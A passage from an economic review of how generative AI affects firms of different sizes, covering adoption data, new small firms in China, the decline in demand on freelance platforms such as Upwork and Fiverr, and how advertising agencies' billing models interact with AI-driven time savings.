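Payment records give a similar picture of mid-sized firms. Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, counts how many of its customers pay for AI products. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that on this measure more than half of businesses had adopted AI by September 2026, and that adoption was growing fastest among large and medium-sized ones. Ramp's customers are disproportionately technology companies, and its data leave out free tools and AI built into other software. Small firms are probably the most likely to rely on free versions, so they may lag less than Ramp's records suggest.

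The St. Louis Fed adds that industry matters much more than size in Ramp's data. In the Census data for May 2026, 39.7 percent of information businesses used AI, compared with around 14 percent of retailers. That gap of about 26 points is larger than the one between the highest and lowest size classes in October. A 20-person software company may well be more likely to use AI than a 200-person chain of shops, so an industry's mix of firms can affect how its mid-sized firms appear to be doing.

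### Why job postings make the gap look larger

Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found a much wider gap in AI adoption between firms. It ranked US firms by how many jobs they posted and counted a firm as an adopter if at least one posting mentioned AI. In 2025, 1.3 percent of firms in the bottom third were adopters, compared with 2.0 percent in the middle third, 11.1 percent in the top third and 49.9 percent in the top 1 percent. That top 1 percent accounted for almost 90 percent of all postings that mentioned AI.

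Part of this gap is arithmetic, because a firm with more postings has more chances to mention AI. Suppose every posting at every firm had the same 1 percent chance of mentioning AI. A firm with one posting would have a 1 percent chance of counting as an adopter. With 20 postings its chance would be 18 percent, and with 70 it would be about 51 percent, even though all the firms were equally interested in AI. Ranking firms by postings strengthens the effect, because it puts the firms with the most chances in the top group. It would also treat a fast-growing start-up with many vacancies as larger than a stable company of 400 people that rarely hires.

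Job advertisements can also miss firms that use AI without hiring for it. A bakery owner who writes menus with ChatGPT has no reason to advertise for AI skills, whereas a bank that builds its own system has to recruit people to do it. Indeed's figures are therefore better evidence of which firms build a workforce around AI than of which firms use it. Large firms do seem to be far ahead in building such a workforce.

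The middle third in a ranking of all firms probably consists mostly of small firms, because most employers are small. Most mid-sized firms, those with 50 to 499 employees, are likely to be in the top third, so Indeed's 2.0 percent figure is very weak evidence about them.

### Large companies that buy ChatGPT Enterprise

Surveys and job advertisements show whether a firm uses AI, but not how much. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) measured use directly from OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of ChatGPT that organisations buy and administer centrally. They matched accounts to the financial data of US public companies and compared 417 adopters with 11,784 companies without an account. OpenAI employed or paid all five authors.

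The adopters were much larger than the other companies. Their median workforce was 2,934, compared with 424, and their median revenue was about $2.3 billion, compared with $210 million. Companies in the top quarter by revenue were 6.9 percentage points more likely to adopt than others, and those in the top 5 percent were 9.8 points more likely. These differences are big given that only about 3 percent of the sample adopted AI. They are slightly larger when companies are compared within their own industry, so they do not arise simply because big companies are in industries where adoption is more common.

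Among adopters, however, larger companies sent fewer messages, had fewer active users and generated less text per employee. Chatterji and colleagues suggest this may be a mechanical effect of size or a sign that AI spreads slowly through big organisations. An example of the mechanical effect is a retailer with 100,000 shop workers, which would have low use per employee even if everyone at its head office used ChatGPT all day.

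Adoption was related to past spending as well as size. Companies that had previously spent more per employee on selling, general and administrative costs, which include marketing, training and management, were more likely to adopt AI. Outside technology and research-heavy industries, the pattern was weaker and not statistically significant. Still, it suggests that the fixed cost of adoption includes years of earlier spending on how a company is run, as well as the price of the software.

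These results don't settle anything about mid-sized firms. Chatterji and colleagues warn that public companies are already large relative to the wider economy, and that the relationship between size and adoption "could be steeper, flatter, or nonlinear" among small private firms, start-ups and mid-market firms. They also left out companies known to use other OpenAI products, including ChatGPT Business, and counted companies that had bought only a rival's AI as non-adopters. The omission of rivals' products is a serious gap, because Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI among the providers that Ramp tracks.

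### What smaller and mid-sized firms spend

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 750 executives, mostly chief financial officers, conducted around the end of 2025. The sample comes closer to representing mid-sized firms, with a median of 118 employees. About 59 percent of firms had invested in AI in 2025, and 85 percent expected to do so in 2026, many of the smaller ones for the first time. These rates are far above the Census figures, partly because the sample includes fewer tiny firms and many finance firms, and partly because the survey asks about a whole year.

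Baslandze and colleagues divide firms at 500 employees, so their "small" group also includes mid-sized firms. The median firm in that group expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, compared with $300,000 for larger firms. About 1 percent of the smaller group planned to spend more than $1 million, compared with 31 percent of the larger one. If a useful custom system costs millions of dollars, hardly any mid-sized firms are buying one.

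Smaller firms nevertheless spend somewhat more on AI per employee than large ones. They put 64 percent of their AI budget into subscriptions, services and training and 24 percent into developing their own systems. For large firms the shares are 55 and 31 percent. This gap is too small to divide firms strictly into small ones that rent AI and large ones that build it. But with a budget of $12,500, a smaller firm has only about $3,000 for development, which might pay for connecting a chatbot to a customer list but would not pay for rebuilding a claims department.

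Firms that had not invested in AI in 2025 were much less likely to say it was too expensive (18 percent) than to say that the technology was immature (42 percent), that their staff lacked training (36 percent) or that they worried about privacy (36 percent). Training staff and securing data are also fixed costs in a broad sense, so these answers do not rule out a disadvantage for mid-sized firms, but they suggest that cheaper software alone would not remove it. The question went only to firms that had bought nothing, so the answers would miss any firms that pay for subscriptions but find a custom system too expensive.

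### New firms in China

The small end of the barbell can grow only if small firms multiply or sell more. The most detailed evidence that generative AI is creating new small firms comes from China. *AI as "Co-founder"* uses records of 12.8 million companies registered between 2021 and 2024. It divides the country into hexagons of about five square kilometres and classes a hexagon as high-AI if anyone based there filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019. About 6 percent of hexagons qualify. The patents are a proxy for local people who understand AI and could use the new tools. The study compares high-AI hexagons with others in the same city, before and after ChatGPT's release, so a city-wide policy or slump cannot explain the difference. OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT in mainland China, but some people there reached it by other routes, and Baidu, Alibaba and others soon launched their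 own chatbots.

High-AI hexagons gained about five extra firms a quarter, because the increase in small firms outweighed the fall in large ones. Over two years this adds up to roughly 410,000 firms, or 6 percent of all those founded in China. The increase was strongest in retail and business services, and among firms that apply AI rather than develop it. There was little change or a decline in construction and manufacturing.

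"Small" here means that the owners registered less than 1 million yuan of capital (about $140,000), regardless of how many staff the firm has. The founding executive team averages about two people in both small and large firms, so the fall in new "large" firms is a fall in better-funded start-ups, not mid-sized employers.

The study's explanation is that AI now does some of the coding, marketing, legal drafting and customer service for which founders used to need partners, money or experience, so some founders start smaller firms than they once would have. The best evidence for this comes from people who had founded a company before. After ChatGPT's release, those in high-AI areas became less likely to register more capital than they had for their previous firm. Among small new firms, the drop was 5.4 percentage points. First-time founders also became more common, as experienced founders'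 share of small new firms fell by about 2.5 points.

The evidence that AI replaces partners and managers is much weaker. The average number of executives fell by 0.016 from a base of about two, or one fewer executive for every 62 new firms. The average number of shareholders fell by 0.02 from about 1.5. Both changes are statistically significant because the dataset is very large, but they are too small to suggest a new kind of company.

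Comparing numbers of firms instead of percentages can also mislead, because high-AI hexagons are mostly in busy business districts. If small-firm registrations rose by half everywhere for a reason unrelated to AI, a hexagon that used to get 20 a quarter would gain ten and one that used to get two would gain one, and the comparison would attribute the difference of nine to AI. An unrelated rise may well have happened, since China lifted its pandemic controls within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Small firms' share of all registrations rose from 34 to 51 percent nationwide.

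The study includes checks that partly answer this. A general recovery should have helped innovative districts of any kind, but the effect largely vanished when the analysis used other patents in place of AI patents. It was 80 to 85 percent smaller when the analysis instead used the part of earlier start-up activity that was unrelated to AI patents. However, limiting the influence of hexagons with extreme numbers reduced the main estimate from about 5.0 extra firms to between 2.5 and 3.7. Generative AI probably did encourage people to found small companies in these areas, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

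### Will the new firms grow?

Evidence for the United States is thinner. Applications to start a business jumped in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and were still well above their earlier level when it appeared, so a high number today is weak evidence of an effect from AI. Many applicants also never hire anyone. The Census survey of AI use, the main source on adoption, covers only businesses with employees, so it leaves out the one-person firms at the centre of the popular story.

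The remaining evidence comes from selected groups of start-ups. Kim and Kang found that solo founders became more common on the launch site Product Hunt, but teams kept most of the top places. Chatterji and colleagues cite Kim and Koning (2026), who found that start-ups built around AI are smaller and flatter than comparable firms and have a larger share of engineers on staff. Both findings fit the idea that AI lets people start firms with fewer colleagues, but neither shows that such firms last or that they take customers from firms of 100 people.

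Whether new firms hire matters more for the number of mid-sized firms than how many new firms there are. Many mid-sized firms were once small firms that grew. If today's founders add customers without adding staff, as UNC Kenan-Flagler reports some already do, fewer of their firms will reach 50 employees. The number of mid-sized firms, measured by employment, could then shrink over a decade even if none failed. Most new firms may also stay tiny in sales as well as staff, or close within a few years, as new businesses often do. The oldest start-ups founded since ChatGPT's release are only four years old, and the Chinese study counts registrations but doesn't track what happened to the firms afterwards.

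### Using AI and gaining from it

A firm counts as an adopter in the Census data if it used AI for anything in a two-week period, even if it has not reorganised its work. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57 percent of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Employees sometimes use AI for their own tasks when their firm has not adopted it, and some firms run AI in a process without any employee using it directly.

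Most executives report little effect from AI so far. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 percent of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years. The finance chiefs surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues were more positive. They estimated that AI raised output per worker by an average of 1.8 percent in 2025, but their separate estimates of its effects on revenue and employment implied a gain of only 0.6 percent.

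Even the lower figure may overstate efficiency, because it is based on revenue. A firm that used AI to charge more for the same work would appear more productive. Baslandze and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can include changes in markups, so it can't show whether firms became more efficient or gained power over prices.

Access to a chatbot can also hurt a business. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by economists at Stanford, describes an experiment that gave an AI assistant to entrepreneurs in Kenya. Less skilled entrepreneurs earned lower revenues and profits with the assistant than similar entrepreneurs without it, apparently because they followed generic advice that did not suit their business. Stronger entrepreneurs picked out the suggestions that suited theirs. This casts doubt on the popular claim that AI puts small firms on an equal footing with bigger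 ones. AI helps beginners most in customer support and similar jobs, but running a business involves judging which advice to ignore.

Firms that use AI more extensively tend to perform better. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that commercial performance rises with the number of functions and tasks in which a firm uses AI and with its investment in changing operations. SIEPR cites research by Ramp in which firms that adopted AI increased employment by 10 percent over the next two years, with the growth coming from those that spent most per employee. However, successful firms have more money to spend on AI, so some of the connection probably exists because better performance leads to more AI use.

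In the Census data, firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in changing their operations were also more likely to report that it had reduced employment. Employees' use of AI for their own tasks had no significant link to job cuts once both were taken into account. Such cuts are still rare. Tabarrok reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 95.7 percent of firms said AI had not changed their employment, 2.3 percent said AI had increased it and 2.0 percent said AI had reduced it, with similar answers from firms of every size.

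The finance chiefs did expect AI's effect on headcount to differ by firm size in 2026. Those at firms with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce headcount by 0.7 percent, while those at smaller firms expected a slight increase. Both groups expected output per worker to rise by about 3 percent. If they are right, AI will shift a small share of jobs away from the largest firms, whereas under the barbell hypothesis those firms would gain jobs. The survey does not show whether small or mid-sized firms would gain the shifted jobs.

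## Freelance platforms

Businesses use platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr to hire freelancers for short jobs, like translating a contract or building a website. Clients can stop hiring there without laying anyone off, so AI's effects should appear on these platforms sooner than in ordinary employment. Data on freelancers can show whether clients buy less work once they have AI, and whether the best or the weakest freelancers lose more work, but they can't show how mid-sized firms are doing.

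### Do clients replace freelancers with AI?

The most direct evidence comes from *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026), which uses payment records from Ramp, an expense-management company, to track companies' spending from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. Stevens, Ramp's director of applied sciences, included only companies that had paid a freelance platform in each of the first two quarters of 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The study counts payments to seven platforms, including Upwork, Fiverr and Toptal, and to two AI suppliers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

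The platforms' share of these companies' total spending fell from 0.66 percent in the last quarter of 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the companies that used a platform in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on platforms three years later.

Stevens uses a version of difference-in-differences to test whether these trends are related. Stevens sorts companies into four groups by the share of their spending that went to freelance platforms in the second quarter of 2022, assuming that those relying most on freelancers had the most to gain from AI. By the third quarter of 2025, the platforms' share of spending had fallen by 15 percentage points more in the most reliant group than in the least reliant one, and the AI suppliers' share had risen by 0.8 points more.

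Stevens then divides the AI effect by the freelance effect to estimate how much AI spending accompanies each dollar no longer spent on freelancers. The estimate is about $0.03 for the most reliant group and $0.30 for the next one, and Stevens thinks the true figure probably lies between the two. The $0.30 estimate depends on an effect that is statistically significant only in the final quarter. The $0.03 estimate is also inexact, since dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about $0.05, and the 20- to 25-fold cost saving claimed in the study implies $0.04 to $0.05.

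Even if these estimates are right, replacing freelancers explains very little of the new spending on AI. The freelance platforms' share of the companies' spending fell by about half a percentage point, while the AI suppliers' share rose by almost three. If the companies spent $0.03 on AI for each dollar of freelance work they replaced, that replacement would account for less than 1 percent of the AI spending. At $0.30 per dollar, it would account for between 5 and 6 percent.

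The ratio also doesn't show that AI did the freelancers' work for three cents on the dollar. A company that canceled a $10,000 series of blog posts to save money and bought $300 of chatbot subscriptions for its programmers would have the same ratio, although AI replaced nobody. The figure leaves out AI bought from Google and Microsoft and, as Stevens notes, the cost of engineers and computing when a company builds its own AI tools. It also leaves out the wages of employees who write the prompts and check the results.

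### Other explanations for the fall

Some of the decline would probably have happened without AI. A company that hired a freelancer for a one-off website redesign in spring 2022 would rank among the most reliant companies, and its freelance spending would drop once the website was finished. The most reliant group had spent significantly more on platforms in late 2021 than in early 2022, so its spending may already have been falling. Stevens acknowledges this problem but points out that the later drop was much larger and lasted.

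Stevens sampled only companies that used freelancers in early 2022, so some were bound to stop over time, and companies that started later are not in the sample. The finding that more than half had stopped by 2025 would mean more if we knew how many of the companies using platforms in 2018 had stopped by 2021.

A company can also stop paying a platform and still pay people for the work. A start-up that grows from five employees to 50 may hire its own designer, and a client who has found a good freelancer may start paying that person directly. Growth alone also reduces the platforms' share of a company's spending, because a company that doubles its other spending halves that share even if it hires as many freelancers as before. Growth probably matters here, since total payments to the platforms did not start to shrink until about the third quarter of 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT's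 release.

Upwork's accounts help show how typical Ramp's customers are. According to Upwork (2025), clients spent $1,018 million through the platform in the third quarter of 2025, 2 percent more than a year earlier. In that quarter, freelance platforms' share of spending by Ramp's customers was almost 80 percent below its level in late 2021. The many technology companies among Ramp's customers may have been unusually quick to replace freelancers, or may have grown faster than other clients.

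Job posts offer more general evidence that AI reduced demand. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025), cited by Stevens, found large declines in posts for writing, coding and image creation on an online freelance platform. A general slump would have reduced posts for all kinds of work, so a decline concentrated in tasks that AI can do is better evidence of replacement than a fall in total spending. Posts don't show whether the client hired anyone or how much the job paid. Other research that Stevens reviews found that demand fell by 20 to 50 percent for writing and translation, but held steady or grew for machine-learning programming and chatbot development.

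### The platforms in 2026

Client spending on Upwork fell during 2026. In the second quarter, clients spent 4 percent less than a year earlier (Upwork, 2026), and the company's chief executive, Hayden Brown, said that "lower-complexity work continues to shift toward automation". In the third quarter, they spent $914 million, 10 percent less than a year earlier (Upwork, 2026). Upwork expects its fourth-quarter revenue to be almost 13 percent lower than a year earlier (FinancialContent, 2026).

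Fiverr has had similar trouble. It cut its forecasts in July and turned to more complex projects (Globes, *Fiverr cuts guidance as AI bites*, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue of $90.9 million beat the reduced forecast, but *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Edgeman, 2026) reports that management expects weak search traffic to last into 2027. Fiverr's chief executive blames a fundamental upheaval in internet search (PYMNTS, *Fiverr Pivots to AI Agents as Traditional Search Erodes*, 2026).

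Upwork also says that AI assistants are disrupting the searches that used to bring it clients. AI can therefore hurt a platform without doing any freelancer's job. For example, a restaurant owner who once searched online for a menu designer might have found Fiverr. A chatbot might now design the menu itself or recommend a local studio. Fiverr loses the sale in both cases, but AI replaces a designer only in the first. The companies don't separate these two kinds of loss in their accounts.

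### Did a strong track record protect freelancers?

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024), the first large study of which freelancers lost work, found that a good record did not protect them. It used the work histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023 to compare people who sold writing, editing and proofreading with people in less affected occupations, before and after ChatGPT's release. The writers' monthly jobs fell by 2 percent and their monthly earnings by 5.2 percent relative to the others. Designers and illustrators had almost identical losses after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared in 2022, so a slump specific to writing is less likely to explain the result.

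Hui and colleagues then tested whether better freelancers lost less. They measured quality by past jobs, past earnings, the skill level earlier clients had asked for, success rate, hourly rate and Upwork's "Top Rated" badge. None of these reduced the loss. On most measures the better freelancers seemed to lose somewhat more, but many differences were not statistically significant, especially for income, and the researchers call the evidence "suggestive".

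Later summaries were less cautious. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, says that top performers are "hit hardest". Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer*, written by the researchers themselves, says that highly skilled freelancers were disproportionately affected. The press release also repeats the paper's figure that every 1 percent increase in past earnings brought an additional 0.5 percent drop in jobs, which can hardly be right as worded. A freelancer who had earned 20 percent more than a colleague would then lose about 10 percent more jobs, when the average loss was only 2 percent. The figure makes more sense if past earnings are on a logarithmic scale, in which case doubling them would add about a third of a percentage point to the loss.

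Hui and colleagues offer several explanations for why top freelancers were hit harder. AI may narrow the skill gap between them and other freelancers, or they may take on different jobs that are easier to automate. They also charged more and did not cut their prices significantly after AI arrived, so a cheap substitute would tempt their clients most. The data can't separate these explanations and end five months after ChatGPT's release, when the technology was much weaker than it is now.

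### Do clients now choose on price?

*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) examines whether clients now give less weight to a freelancer's "human capital" (skills, education, experience and reputation) and more to price. If AI made freelancers' work more alike, clients would have less reason to pay extra for a better profile. The study covers 49,610 Upwork freelancers who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026.

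The method has four steps:

1. Siddiq and Zhang divide each freelancer's profile into four blocks. Self-presentation covers the title, description and listed skills. Credentials cover education, past employment and portfolio, and reputation covers earlier contracts, ratings and client comments. The last block is the posted hourly rate. A language model turns the text in each block into a list of 384 numbers, with similar numbers for texts of similar meaning.
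2. For each quarter, they fit a regression that predicts how many contracts each freelancer wins from these four blocks. They always test the prediction on freelancers whom they left out when fitting it.
3. They work out how much each block contributes to the prediction. With four blocks there are 16 possible combinations, so they fit all 16 versions of the model and average the difference that adding a block makes. The results are called Shapley values. In a simplified example, the average freelancer wins two contracts and the model predicts three for a certain translator. The extra contract might consist of 0.5 from reputation, 0.4 from credentials, 0.2 from self-presentation and minus 0.1 from price.
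4. They use difference-in-differences to compare how these contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in job categories with more and less AI exposure.

The table compares translation, the most exposed category, with one that has no exposure. The last two rows come from a separate test that splits freelancers in half, first by the strength of their profiles before ChatGPT and then by price.

| Change after ChatGPT's release, relative to an unexposed category | Whole period | April 2025 to March 2026 |
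|---|---|---|
| Contracts per freelancer | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of human capital to predicted contracts | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of price to predicted contracts | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Lead of strong profiles over weak ones | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Lead of expensive freelancers over cheap ones | −3.2% (not significant) | −7.9% |

Siddiq and Zhang conclude that AI is making freelance work more like a commodity, which buyers choose mainly on price. The effects grew over the period as AI improved and spread, which is consistent with this conclusion.

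The 7.8 percent figure doesn't mean that clients give qualifications 7.8 percent less weight, because the Shapley values have to add up to predicted demand. Demand for the most exposed freelancers fell by about 7 percent, so the four contributions had to fall by about that much in total. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge this and stress that the contribution of price rose anyway. But the decline may have shown up in the other three contributions because a linguistics degree and 40 past translation jobs identify someone as a translator, whereas a rate of $25 an hour does not. If clients bought less translation but chose among translators exactly as before, the regression would probably still attribute most of the decline to the text in translators' profiles.

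Comparing strong and weak profiles is more informative because it shows whether the better sellers' advantage shrank. But profile strength has a correlation of 0.71 with the number of contracts a freelancer won before ChatGPT. The "strong" group therefore consists largely of people who were busy at the time, and busy freelancers tend to have quieter years later. This would distort the result only if it happened more in exposed categories.

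To check how easily chance could produce their results, Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the AI exposure scores among the 102 job categories 2,000 times and repeated the analysis. For the final year, 17 percent of the shuffles changed the lead of strong profiles by at least as much as the real scores did, and 12 percent did so for the lead of expensive freelancers. Either result alone could plausibly be a coincidence, but only 0.5 percent of the shuffles reproduced both falls, which makes the overall pattern more convincing than either part.

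### What the Upwork data leave out

Siddiq and Zhang saw each profile only once, in March 2026. They reconstructed reputations from dated contracts, but the descriptions, skills and hourly rates are those of 2026, and clients in 2021 may have seen something different. The problem seems modest for hourly rates, because the 2026 rates correlate at 0.85 with what the same people earned per hour before ChatGPT. But a translator who cut their rate from $60 to $30 after losing clients would count as a cheap translator for the whole period.

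The study excludes freelancers who closed their accounts before March 2026. If good translators with other options left first, it understates strong sellers' losses. If the weakest left first, it understates weak sellers' losses and exaggerates how far the gap has narrowed.

The study also leaves out newcomers, because it includes only people who won a contract in 2022. That rule excluded about three-quarters of the 201,857 profiles on the site. When a client switched from an established translator to someone who joined in 2024, the data show the lost contract but not the newcomer's gain. Some of the measured fall in demand could therefore be work that moved to new sellers.

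The exposure scores are also out of date. They cover only language models, and are 0.8 for translation, 0.62 for article writing, 0.05 for most software development and zero for graphic design. Yet Hui and colleagues found that designers lost about as much work to image generators as writers lost to ChatGPT. Siddiq and Zhang's "unexposed" freelancers therefore include many whom AI has affected, so the study may understate the losses of translators and writers. It is best read as a comparison of text-based jobs with other jobs, and provides little evidence about designers and programmers.

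### When everyone can write a good application

Clients might also rely less on profiles because AI has made it harder to tell good freelancers from bad ones. A tailored application used to be a useful signal of quality because it took time to write, and people serious about a job were more willing to put in that time.

Suppose half of all applicants are good, and 80 percent of the good ones tailor their letters but only 20 percent of the others do. A client who reads a tailored letter can then be 80 percent sure that its writer is good. If AI tools raise both rates to 90 percent without changing how good the applicants are, that probability falls to 50 percent, and a tailored letter no longer helps the client identify good applicants.

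Siddiq and Zhang review several studies that found this effect. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) showed that AI can make screening applicants less accurate, because it improves the apparent quality of cover letters and narrows the difference between experts and non-experts. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied an AI tool for writing cover letters on a freelance platform. Letters became better tailored to the job, but tailoring became a weaker predictor of whether the client replied. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) likewise found that customised letters lost some of their advantage.

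Better writing can still help individual applicants. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025) found that algorithmic writing assistance on CVs increased hiring, though an applicant may gain more from such help while few others have it. Clients use AI too, and Wiles and Horton (2026) found that job posts drafted by AI are more generic and give freelancers less information about the work. Clients and freelancers therefore both now have less information to judge by. Upwork supplies some of these tools itself, including one that writes proposals for freelancers.

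Weaker signals and compression can both narrow the gap between strong and weak sellers, but they affect clients differently. Under compression, the cheaper freelancer's work has become almost as good as the expensive one's, and clients benefit from paying less. When signals weaken, the expensive freelancer may still be much better, but clients can't see it, so they save money on some jobs and get poor work on others. After a few bad experiences, they might return to people they have hired before, which would help established sellers and make it harder for newcomers to start.

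Siddiq and Zhang argue that weaker signals are not the whole explanation, because the contributions of education, work history and client ratings fell along with that of self-description. AI can't easily invent a degree or 50 good reviews. But their argument is weakened by the fact that these parts of a profile also reveal which kind of work a freelancer sells.

### More competition for cheaper jobs

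Freelancers' behaviour partly fits compression. Knowledge at Wharton describes research by Yiu, Seamans and Raj, who used 6.6 million monthly records of how 312,143 freelancers applied for work on a large platform. Total contracts and earnings on the platform held steady after ChatGPT's release, but established freelancers submitted 51 to 62 percent fewer bids, and the drop lasted almost a year.

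Copywriters and translators, who faced falling demand, were more likely to move into other kinds of work. In software and data analysis, demand changed less, but many more people, particularly from abroad, bid for jobs. Raj suggests that AI helped these newcomers overcome language barriers or a lack of formal training. Established freelancers in those fields shifted their bids from jobs worth over $1,000 toward mid- and low-value ones, and the most skilled did so most often.

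The fall in bids is too large to blame on AI alone. In any group of people chosen because they were active at one date, some will later find permanent jobs or lose interest. Such departures don't as easily explain the shift towards cheaper jobs, since that shift concerns which jobs people bid for rather than how many. The shift also goes against the idea that the middle is emptying, because it brings more skilled sellers into the middle and lower parts of the market.

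### Growth in high-value and AI-related work

The platforms are more optimistic, saying that complex work is replacing the simple work that disappears. Upwork reports that spending per client reached a record $5,418 in the third quarter of 2026, and that contracts worth at least $100,000 increased by 7 percent. Spending on freelancers with AI skills rose by 55 percent to $112 million. The table compares these figures with those for the same quarter of 2025. Some values are calculated from the company's reports.

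| Upwork, third quarter | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total client spending | $1,018 million | $914 million | −10% |
| Spending on freelancers with AI skills | about $72 million | $112 million | +55% |
| All other spending | about $945 million | about $802 million | −15% |
| Active clients | 794,000 | about 717,000 | −10% |
| Spending per active client | $5,036 | $5,418 | +8% |

The extra $40 million for AI-skilled freelancers replaced less than a third of the $143 million that disappeared elsewhere. Even the $40 million may exaggerate how much work was new, since a video editor who adds an AI tool to a list of skills might now count as AI-skilled and still edit the same videos. In the second quarter, Upwork used a different label, "AI-related work", which grew by 22 percent, compared with 53 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The two labels may cover quite different things,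 so the figures don't show whether growth sped up or slowed during 2026.

Spending per client on Upwork is at a record, but this average can rise without any client spending more if small clients leave. Suppose five clients spend $1,000 each and five spend $9,000 each, an average of $5,000. If two of the small clients leave, the average rises to $6,000. Upwork has lost about a tenth of its clients in a year, and if those who left were mostly small, their departure would explain much of the rise. The growth in contracts worth $100,000 or more is better evidence of demand for large projects, though the company doesn't say how many of these contracts there are.

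Liu, Matsuda and Burlacu (2026), of Upwork's research institute, report in *In-Demand Skills 2026* that freelancers' earnings from skills that explicitly mention AI grew by 109 percent in 2025, while earnings from the other skills grew by 23 percent. They conclude that AI is changing work, not replacing it. But the comparison covers only the fastest-growing skills in each category and only clients in the United States. Total spending on Upwork fell by 0.2 percent in the first nine months of 2025, so growth of 23 percent can't be typical of work without AI.

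Liu and colleagues also point out that the most sought-after skills, such as web development and graphic design, hardly changed from the year before. But rankings are a poor test of whether demand has fallen, because the order would stay the same if spending on every skill dropped by 15 percent.

### A split by task more than a missing middle

The evidence best supports a split in demand by type of task. Demand has fallen for writing, translation and other work that AI can deliver from a short description, and has grown for people who can build or apply AI systems. Large projects also seem to be holding up better than small ones. Payment records, job posts, contract histories and the platforms' accounts all support this pattern, although each has serious gaps and the decline in search traffic makes the 2026 figures hard to interpret.

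Generative AI may also be narrowing the gap between strong and weak freelancers in the exposed fields. Strong freelancers have lost at least as much as weak ones, and clients may have begun to favour cheaper sellers since 2025. The evidence for this shift is weaker than the evidence that demand has fallen.

None of the studies shows that the middle of the quality range is emptying. Siddiq and Zhang compare two halves of the market, which can't reveal a gap in the middle. Hui and colleagues test whether losses rise or fall steadily with quality, which would also miss such a gap. They find that the best freelancers had no protection, which fits badly with the model in which AI drives out middling creators and spares the best. A proper test would divide freelancers or contracts into at least three groups by quality and follow each group's share of spending. Upwork has the data to do this but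 publishes only selected figures.

If clients choose more on price, individual freelancers have less power over what they charge, and if the busiest sellers are losing their lead, sales among freelancers may be becoming less concentrated. Both would be the opposite of the forecast rise in market power. These are inferences from who wins contracts, since no study here measures freelancers' markups or their shares of total sales.

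Upwork kept 19.4 percent of client spending as revenue in the third quarter of 2024, 19.8 percent a year later and 20.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. A platform that can take a slightly larger share while its clients leave probably has some market power over those who stay. But part of Upwork's revenue comes from advertising and subscriptions, so the increase may reflect sales of additional services rather than higher fees for the same service.

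The decline is also relevant to the theory that AI will shrink firms by making it cheaper to buy work from outsiders. So far, AI seems to have helped clients manage without freelancers more than it has helped them find and hire more. This could change as AI agents start hiring. Upwork opened its marketplace to them in August 2026 and reports that spending on work started by agents more than doubled between September and October, but it doesn't say how small the initial amount was.

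A mid-sized firm, such as a 100-person agency, whose revenue comes from product descriptions and routine translation faces the same loss of demand as the freelancers who do that work. But clients on these platforms mostly buy separate, clearly defined tasks, while agencies often combine such tasks with planning, coordination and responsibility for the result. Losses among freelance copywriters are therefore a poor guide to how much business an agency will lose.

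## Advertising and creative agencies

How AI affects an advertising agency depends heavily on how its clients pay. An agency that charges by the hour loses income when a job takes less time, while one that earns a margin on advertising space does not.

### How agencies earn money

Clients billed by the hour pay a rate that covers wages, overheads and some profit. A retainer is a regular fee for a team's work, usually based on estimated hours, and a project fee covers a single job. Media agencies, which plan campaigns and buy advertising space, may also take a commission on what the client spends. In a practice called principal media, they buy the space themselves and resell it at a higher price.

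*Predictions 2026*, an October 2025 report from Forrester, a research firm that advises marketing executives, says that low-margin projects have replaced once-lucrative retainers. Forrester predicted that principal media, ad space that agencies buy and resell to clients, would account for nearly a third of agency billings in 2026. Supporters of the practice point to discounts and guarantees, while critics worry that clients may not know what the agency paid for the space.

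Suppose a campaign takes 200 hours. The agency charges $150 an hour and spends $100 an hour on wages and overheads. AI then cuts the time to 120 hours and costs $1,000 to run.

| | Client pays | Agency's costs | Agency's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $30,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| With AI, billed by the hour | $18,000 | $13,000 | $5,000 |
| With AI, same fee as before | $30,000 | $13,000 | $17,000 |
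| With AI, fee renegotiated | $22,000 | $13,000 | $9,000 |

AI lowers the agency's costs by $7,000 in all three cases. With hourly billing, the client pays $12,000 less and the agency's profit halves. If the agency could fill the 80 spare hours with similar work, its profit would rise to about $8,300. With a fixed fee, the agency keeps the whole saving, probably until the client asks for a lower price at renewal. A media agency that earns a 3 percent commission on $1 million of advertising gets $30,000 however long the work takes.

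### The layers of the industry

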